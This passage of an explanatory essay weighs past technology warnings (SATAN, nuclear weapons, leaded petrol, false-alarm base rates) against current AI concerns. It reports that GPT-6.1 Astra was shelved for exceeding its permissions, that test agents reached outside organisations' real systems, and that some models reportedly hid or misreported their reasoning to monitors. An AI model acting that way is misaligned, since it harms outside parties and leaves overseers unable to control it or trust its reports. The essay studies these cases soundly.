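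Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview, notes a better objection from sceptics: GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many security tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against anyone who expected immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic, which had predicted more frequent and destructive attacks without saying when. A few months is a short time to look for such an increase, and most victims don't know which tools their attackers used.

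People with no stake in Anthropic's valuation have supported at least the claim about the trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written bug reports suddenly went from being a joke to being worth reading in early 2026. The programmer Simon Willison conceded that calling a model "too dangerous to release" was a great way to create buzz, but according to The Decoder, he expected that the caution was warranted in this case. Overall, Anthropic's claims about what the model could do have held up well, though its claims about what would happen if everyone had it remain untested.

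### Is Mythos another SATAN?

Pessimists Archive, which collects old scares about new technology, published its history of SATAN as a precedent for Mythos. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that campaigns against controls on ideas and software, sponsored the post. Pessimists Archive stops short of predicting that the new fear will turn out like the old one, and ends the post by asking whether things are different this time.

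The two tools are similar in that both search automatically for security weaknesses, their makers wanted to help defenders, and people argued about whether the public could be trusted with them. Farmer mocked the view that some tools, like magic swords, must stay with "the computer gods". Pessimists Archive applies his phrase to the partners in Project Glasswing, most of which are very large companies.

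But SATAN checked only for known weaknesses, most of which already had a fix that an administrator could apply the same day. Mythos Preview finds flaws that nobody has fixed and, unlike SATAN, can also write the exploits. The best argument for a restricted release, which did not apply to SATAN, is that it gives developers time to repair these flaws first. If a repair takes 30 days and everyone gets the tool at once, attackers have a month in which even the most careful user has no defence. If developers get the tool a month earlier, the fix is ready by the time attackers can use it.

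The head start helps less if users don't install the fix. In his survey, Farmer found many prominent websites still vulnerable long after SATAN's release. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the hole was, which puts users who are slow to install it in more danger than before. The people who write the fixes are short of time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports. As Pessimists Archive points out, a model that can also repair the flaws it finds would help with this lack of time.

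Anthropic also kept more control over its model than SATAN's makers kept over their tool. Anyone who downloaded SATAN had a permanent copy. Anthropic runs its model on computers that it or its cloud partners control, so it can see how people use the model and revoke their access. By October 2026 it had set up three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. Farmer believed that controlled distribution never works. The main threat to Anthropic's controlled distribution is a rival with an equally capable model and looser rules.

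We can't infer from the history of SATAN how an open release of Mythos Preview would have gone, because there was not much to steal on the internet when SATAN was released. By Anthropic's estimate, cybercrime cost perhaps $500 billion a year when its model appeared. The comparison is more useful as a warning against vivid language. Experts who compared SATAN to rocket launchers were describing their fears more than the program, and people who write about AI can make the same mistake.

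### A model withheld for how it behaved

OpenAI followed Anthropic's approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules. Axios reported that day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that OpenAI planned to limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

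Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI held it back because of what the model itself did while working for an ordinary user, whereas those who had wanted to hold back encryption, SATAN, GPT-2 or Mythos Preview had worried mainly about what people would do with the technology.

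Checking customers is a sensible defence against criminals, but it doesn't help if the model oversteps its instructions when a trustworthy customer gives it a harmless task. Fazl Barez of Oxford explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help. He warned that training a model to pass the test it failed may leave the cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. This comparison fits the case better than rifles or rocket launchers do, because faulty brakes are dangerous even when nobody misuses the car.

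Such behaviour had precedents, as OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents under test had reached the real systems of outside organisations. But outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about Mythos Preview. Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez welcomed the decision but still wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

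By November the doubts had spread to other models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

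The marketing charge is harder to apply here. The employees spoke anonymously, and several accused their own executives of being out of touch with the risks. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the day the article appeared. Nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, but the alarm did not raise the price. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, called such fears a distraction, though he also said that the labs would have to shut if their models proved unsafe.

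The employees' warning is also harder to check than the one about Mythos Preview, because it comes without named models, published tests or repaired flaws. Keeping the models inside the companies would make checking even harder, and it would not remove the danger. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies use their internal models to write software and do research, so a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage even if it is never sold.

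## How accurate were the warnings about nuclear weapons?

Scientists and politicians made many predictions about nuclear weapons, some of which were remarkably accurate and some of which, made with just as much confidence, were wrong. They made predictions about whether a bomb was possible, what a test might do, how fast other countries would catch up, and how soon a war would come. This record is relevant to the debate about AI because people who take warnings about AI seriously often cite nuclear weapons as the case in which the alarmed scientists were right.

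### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The most famous mistake was a reassurance. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of research on turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting power from this work were "the merest moonshine". An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than twelve years later.

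Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is less foolish in context. Physicists at the time fired charged particles at atoms, and nearly all of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. That method never produced useful power, but the remark, as *Nature* printed it, also covered methods that nobody had thought of yet. The same report described the neutron, an uncharged particle discovered the year before, as certain to prove "a very powerful weapon of research", and neutrons later made the bomb possible. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford feared that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace.

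In 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the number would double at every step. After 80 steps, the reaction would have used up about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, those 80 steps take less than a millionth of a second.

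### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard feared his idea of a nuclear chain reaction from the start. He patented it in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, says that leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy foreign to science. The scheme was unworkable in the form he then had in mind, because he didn't yet know of a suitable element.

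That changed at the end of 1938, when researchers discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Szilard, now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that caution meant playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons.

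The French group published its discovery of the neutrons in March, but nobody had yet published the crucial number, which was how many neutrons each fission released. Under Szilard's plan, laboratories would share results privately, and journals would record the date of each paper so that its authors kept the credit. For a few weeks the plan nearly worked. Fermi's group held back its papers, two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The plan mainly lacked French agreement, and on 7 April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

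The official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to withhold his results to a single published letter. Weart found several reasons in private papers and interviews. Joliot believed in open science. His group doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. If a rival published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought privately circulated copies of papers would reach Germany anyway, and a news release had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the same discovery. They also expected power stations long before bombs, since nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

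Joliot's group estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. After the paper appeared on 22 April, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so too.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor, and Columbia withheld the figure at Szilard's urging. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. By that summer a committee of physicists was checking American papers on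 fission before publication. According to Bernstein, in *Secrets*, the details of plutonium's discovery that December were not published until after the war.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes her as finding limited or ambiguous success at best. Weart, by contrast, thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace's caution about the outcome seems more reasonable, since a working German reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb.

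MIRI also counts the prediction that atomic bombs could play a critical role in the war with Germany as a success. That is generous, because Germany surrendered two months before the first test and never came close to building a bomb. Szilard was right about the physics, but like many of his colleagues he overestimated the Germans. This error had large consequences, because fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pushed to build one.

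### Could a test set fire to the atmosphere?

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, feared that a bomb might burn the whole atmosphere. It might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a reaction attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk it.

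Nobody could learn from trial and error here, because the first error would have been the last. But physicists could check the warning with a calculation. They did so during the war, and in 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a secret report. A nuclear fire spreads only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates:

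safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

A fusion reaction in the air dies out if its safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is above 1. Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked measurements, they deliberately chose values that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows, and that the energy released stays where it is produced. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, mainly because hot electrons give off radiation that escapes through the air. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, when the air reached roughly 100 billion degrees. On their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with the roughly one kilogram that underwent fission in the Nagasaki bomb.

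A safety factor of 1.6 is not a large margin, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Expert calculations about bombs can be badly wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. But later work strengthened the conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting even the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and sea water with twenty times its actual concentration of heavy hydrogen.

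The fear of igniting the atmosphere was unfounded, but it was worth checking. Physicists could check it because the danger depended on properties of nuclei that they could measure or put limits on. They next worried about whether governments would go to war, and no such calculation exists for that.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the American government about what would happen after the war. James Franck chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists wanted to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They also made several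 forecasts specific enough to check against what happened.

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Without effective international control, an arms race | By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads |
| Other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
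| They might draw level in eight to ten years | In 1955 the Soviet Union had less than a tenth as many warheads as the United States |
| In ten years, a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT | The first test, five weeks later, was at least that powerful |
| The race was likely to lead to war | No nuclear war so far |

The forecast about the Soviet bomb is the most impressive, though it came true partly because of spying. Franck and colleagues argued that Soviet physicists knew enough to retrace the American steps on their own. But spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but probably not as soon.

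Franck and colleagues were less accurate about what an arms race would lead to. They thought the threat of overwhelming retaliation would not protect the United States, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The only other protection they could think of was spreading the country's cities and factories over a much wider area. American governments relied on the threat of retaliation instead of dispersing the cities, and no such attack has come. That is evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was bad, since American and Soviet leaders worried about a first strike for decades.

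### Two forecasts from the 1960s

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, gave a more definite warning in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said that if the nuclear powers didn't agree to restrict their weapons, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. China tested a bomb in 1964, but nobody exploded one outside a test in the ten years after the speech.

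Most of the arms race that Snow had described went ahead. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground, their stockpiles grew, and France and China stayed out of the agreement. Snow could therefore make only a weak case that the condition for his prediction wasn't met. His certainty was misplaced, but the danger may still have been serious. Even if the chance of an explosion had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of a decade without one.

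At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. By the end of the 1970s about seven countries did, and today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

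Kennedy's estimate of how many countries would have nuclear weapons was much too high, but he was describing what might happen if efforts to stop their spread failed, and he was asking for support for those efforts. Such a warning is hard to judge because it may help prevent what it predicts, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Kennedy gave his warning before several countries that could have built bombs, such as Sweden, decided against it, and before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

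### How governments tried to control the bomb

The first attempts at control were far more ambitious than that treaty. Franck and colleagues had suggested that an international board ration uranium ore, or else keep exact accounts of every pound mined. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, prepared for the American government in March 1946, went further. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's reactor was peaceful, because no country would be allowed to run a dangerous one.

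Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Hatz cites research that blames the failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Hatz also cites work concluding that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Their suspicion is easy to understand, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

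In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people now want to copy for AI. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that they aren't diverting material into weapons. It is less ambitious than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal proposed, because it doesn't own uranium mines or reactors.

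The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made those inspections much more important. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to work towards disarmament. According to one analysis that Hatz reviews, the treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed because the two superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries. Some countries still pursued the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea withdrew in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

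All of these schemes mainly targeted materials and equipment, but in 1979 the American government tried to suppress information. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the law made such information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. A federal judge blocked publication, writing that mistakenly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

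The case collapsed that September, when newspapers began printing a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, and nobody has shown that it helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Publication added little risk because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and a country that wants an atomic bomb has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which requires large and expensive plants. The carbon figure of 1940, by contrast, would have saved a rival from a specific mistake at an early stage.

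### Why has there been no nuclear war?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. One of the four common explanations is deterrence, which means that leaders hold back because they expect retaliation. This fits the Cold War well, since the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years without fighting each other directly. It doesn't explain as well why nuclear weapons weren't used in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where a superpower failed to defeat an enemy that had none.

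Others, including the economist Thomas Schelling, have emphasised a norm against use. Over time, people came to see nuclear weapons as different from all others, so any leader who used one would face outrage at home and abroad. That norm would explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam. But deterrence could also explain it, because American leaders may have feared that China or the Soviet Union would join the war.

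Treaties explain why so few countries have the bomb better than they explain why those countries haven't used it since 1945. American promises of protection are another possible explanation for the small number, because they gave Japan, West Germany and others less need for bombs of their own.

The remaining explanation is luck. On 24 January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened as it fell, and the bomb went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in a secret 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Someone who trusts the engineers can reply that the switch was there for that purpose and worked.

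The historical record can't settle which explanation is right. Deterrence, the norm and the treaties all grew up during the same decades, and we can't run the Cold War again without one of them to see what changes. The absence of war does not even tell us much about how dangerous the period was. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack was the same every year. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would then be:

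| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year. But it is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so someone who started out thinking those two levels equally plausible would still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance.

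There have been more near misses than nuclear wars, so they provide more data. But the evidence is limited because governments have not published full records and experts disagree about how close each one came to disaster. Jones's memo on Goldsboro stayed secret until 2013, and people who accept every fact in it still disagree about whether good design or luck saved North Carolina.

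## How often have warnings about new technologies been right?

Here is how each warning described so far scores on the five questions. "Compared" means someone checked how much the technology added to existing dangers, and "Precautions" means people took steps that might have reduced the harm.

| Warning | Harm and cause | Size | Date | Compared | Precautions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
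| Radio dramas make children addicts | Yes | Partly | No | No | Few | Unresolved |
| Year-2000 bug | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Real faults, exaggerated fears |
| Calculators ruin arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Some | Mostly wrong |
| Search weakens memory and attention | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unresolved |
| Bomb-making instructions online | Yes | No | No | Partly | Some | Unresolved |
| Face search exposes strangers | Yes | No | No | No | Some | Right, scale unknown |
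| Encryption defeats the police | Yes | No | No | No | Some | Greatly exaggerated |
| SATAN wrecks the internet | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Some | Wrong |
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Some | Wrong about GPT-2, right about later models |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unresolved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Unresolved |
| German atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Some | Right about physics, wrong about Germany |
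| A bomb ignites the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Wrong |
| Arms race and nuclear war (Franck Report) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Some | Right about the race, no war so far |
| Nuclear explosions within ten years (Snow) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Some | Wrong |
| 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries (Kennedy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Too high |

All sixteen warnings specified a harm and how it could happen, but only six gave a clear date, and few carefully compared the harm with existing dangers. Five of the sixteen are still unresolved. Dividing the number of correct warnings by sixteen would give a nearly worthless base rate, because these are the cases people bring up in arguments about AI. A useful base rate would need a larger set of warnings, chosen fairly.

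### The case that most alarms are false

Westenberg writes that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record" in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, a reply to two widely read pieces about the damage AI would do to jobs and the economy. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Pessimists Archive, whose press cuttings cover inventions such as electricity, bicycles, lifts and radio. Its admirers include the investor Marc Andreessen, who cited it in his essay *AI Will Save the World*. Pessimists Archive also lists an endorsement from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wondered whether today's statements about AI and human extinction would one day appear there.

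Feifer and his collaborator Louis Anslow spent years reading these cuttings for the archive's podcast. In 1852 a doctor reported a case of incurable insanity from reading novels, and in 1890 a medical journal reported that Philadelphia had banned phonographs from a city park because they might spread disease. Feifer thinks such fears recur because people expect a new thing to replace the old one completely, people mistake a change of habits for a loss, and existing industries defend themselves, as American dairy producers did against margarine.

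Grady and Castro turned stories like these into a general theory in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In their "tech panic cycle," few people worry while a technology is new and rare. Alarm rises as critics, threatened industries and newspapers repeat each other's claims. It falls as the public gets used to the technology, and finally the critics move on to something newer. Orben describes a similar cycle, but she uses it to explain why research comes too late, whereas Grady and Castro use theirs as a reason to doubt the alarm.

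Grady and Castro's examples are printed books, recorded sound and films. The best example is Herbert Samuel, who as Britain's Home Secretary in 1916 blamed the cinema for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, back in the same post, he told Parliament that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro conclude that policymakers should pause any new law specifically on generative AI until the panic reaches its last stage, and that any rules they do need should address actual harms. Feifer's conclusion is milder. He wants people to stop resisting new technology and talk about how to make it safer.

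Many fears about new technologies have proved unfounded, and these cases are worth knowing for anyone alarmed by a new gadget. But Grady and Castro are sometimes too quick to call a fear unfounded. They dismiss musicians' worries about their jobs because recordings did not replace live shows, yet films with sound, which most people welcomed, put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930.

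The cycle is also a poor guide to where a debate is heading. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published in March, people had started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and had stopped talking about the end of the world, which is roughly what Grady and Castro would have predicted. But by September people were talking about it again. Willison (2026) linked to the engineer Bryan Cantrill's reply to a former Anthropic employee who had confirmed that many of the company's researchers thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

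### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is part of a project to illustrate how much harm neglecting precaution can cause. The project's first volume, from 2001, contained only cases in which people ignored a warning and harm followed. Its editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones.

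Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and found 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. The full list appears in a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

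| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The false alarms were the cancer labels on saccharin, the swine-flu vaccinations of 1976, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a leaf disease returned. Global warming, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke were real risks, although earlier writers had dismissed them as false alarms.

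The four in 88 leave out false warnings that governments didn't act on, so they don't give the share of all warnings that were false. The scare about the MMR vaccine was false and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it isn't counted because no government withdrew the vaccine. There is also new evidence on some of the undecided cases. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

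Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made the more serious objection that Hansen and colleagues called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. By his account, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes, so even an imaginary risk could be counted as real.

The study by Hansen and colleagues supports the point that many entries on a published list of false alarms may be real risks or open questions, so each one needs checking. This is narrower than their conclusion that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

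### Leaded petrol

The clearest example of a dismissed warning in *Late lessons* is leaded petrol. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound prevented this. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts how the companies behind the additive called it "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of their advertising. About a dozen workers who made it soon died, and others went mad.

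The head of the US Public Health Service called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. It lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers took up the morning, arguing that there was no evidence of danger to the public. In the afternoon Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company then closed the industry's case by calling the additive an "apparent gift of God".

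A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might still cause poisoning and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years all the research on the additive came from the companies that sold it or from scientists they paid.

The leaded petrol industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, relied on a badly chosen comparison group. He compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics had already pointed out that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people had before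 the industrial revolution. The United States and Europe began to phase out leaded petrol, and the lead in children's blood fell quickly. Researchers now think that no amount of lead is safe for a child's developing brain.

Needleman was a party to this dispute, since his studies of children helped end the use of leaded petrol. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, confirms that experts warned about the additive in the 1920s and that it became standard around the world anyway.

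People at the time could easily have mistaken the alarm over leaded petrol for a tech panic. Newspapers ran headlines about "mad gas" and New York State banned sales, but the worry then faded for about 35 years. If regulators had followed Grady and Castro's advice and waited for fears to subside, they would have found lead in most of the country's petrol and hardly anyone still worried about it.

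### How the archives choose their cases

Feifer describes the subjects of Pessimists Archive as innovations that people now take for granted, which excludes those people gave up, such as leaded petrol. The archive also has a cause. According to the archive, its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and one of its posts, reprinted on Human Progress' *Pessimists Archive* page, has a title that calls banning AI like ChatGPT "stupid". The European Environment Agency started from known hazards and asked whether people could have acted sooner, so it had no reason to include fears that came to nothing. Either way of choosing cases can give a badly wrong estimate of how often warnings are right, even if every entry is accurate.

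Suppose people issue 100 warnings and 10 are right. Suppose also that an archive of panics includes 90 per cent of the false warnings but only 20 per cent of the right ones, while an archive of ignored warnings includes 20 per cent of the false warnings and 90 per cent of the right ones.

| Collection | Right | False | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Archive of panics | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |
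| Archive of ignored warnings | 9 | 18 | 33% |

Suppose 10 of 100 warnings were right, and an archive of panics kept 20% of the right warnings and 90% of the false ones. It would contain 2 right warnings and 81 false ones, so someone who read only that archive would think warnings were right about a quarter as often as they really were. If an archive of disasters kept the reverse shares, its readers would overestimate the warnings' accuracy more than threefold. Anyone who knew these shares could correct for them. For the panic archive, dividing 2 by 0.2 and 81 by 0.9 gives the original 10 right warnings and 90 false ones. Nobody knows the shares for the real archives.

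Some people who worry about AI have therefore asked for a dataset of past warnings that includes both kinds and records whether the technology's builders shared the fear. No widely used dataset like this seems to exist. *The Techno-Optimism Archive Dataset* (2026) is a selection of old press promises that new technologies would solve social and political problems, so it could help check the record of optimists but not of alarmists.

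To build a fair dataset, researchers would have to choose the warnings before looking at the outcomes. They could, for example, take every warning about a new technology in a few newspapers from randomly chosen years. They would still have to decide what counts as a warning and whether to count a hundred articles about the same fear once or a hundred times. The second decision alone could greatly change the proportion of warnings found to be right.

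### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Even a reliable base rate would not settle what to do, because the cost of being wrong matters as well. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × harm averted

Suppose each of the 100 warnings concerns a harm of £1 billion, and a precaution would prevent half of it. At the true rate of 10 per cent, it is worth spending up to £50 million on each warning, although the money will achieve nothing nine times out of ten. Someone who took the rate from the archive of panics would spend at most about £12 million.

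The swine-flu warning of 1976 was a false alarm, but by this test the vaccination programme was a defensible decision. Hansen and Tickner report that the influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. The 1976 programme cost roughly $225 million, including the lawsuits that followed. If vaccination could have prevented all the economic loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its cost at any probability of a pandemic above about 3 per cent. If it could have prevented only a third of the loss, the threshold was nearer 10 per cent.

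But the precaution also did harm. By mid-December 1976, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among people who had been vaccinated. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. His colleagues thought distributing it would then take too long. They may have been right, but the suggestion received little open discussion, and storing the vaccine might have kept most of the benefit with much less risk.

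### Which past cases resemble AI?

People have raised several different warnings about AI, and each should be compared with its own set of past cases. Calculators are a reasonable precedent for the fear that pupils will stop learning, and SATAN and face search are closer precedents for the fear that AI will help criminals. Past warnings about books, records and films provide almost no evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, because nobody had a plausible account of how any of them could do that.

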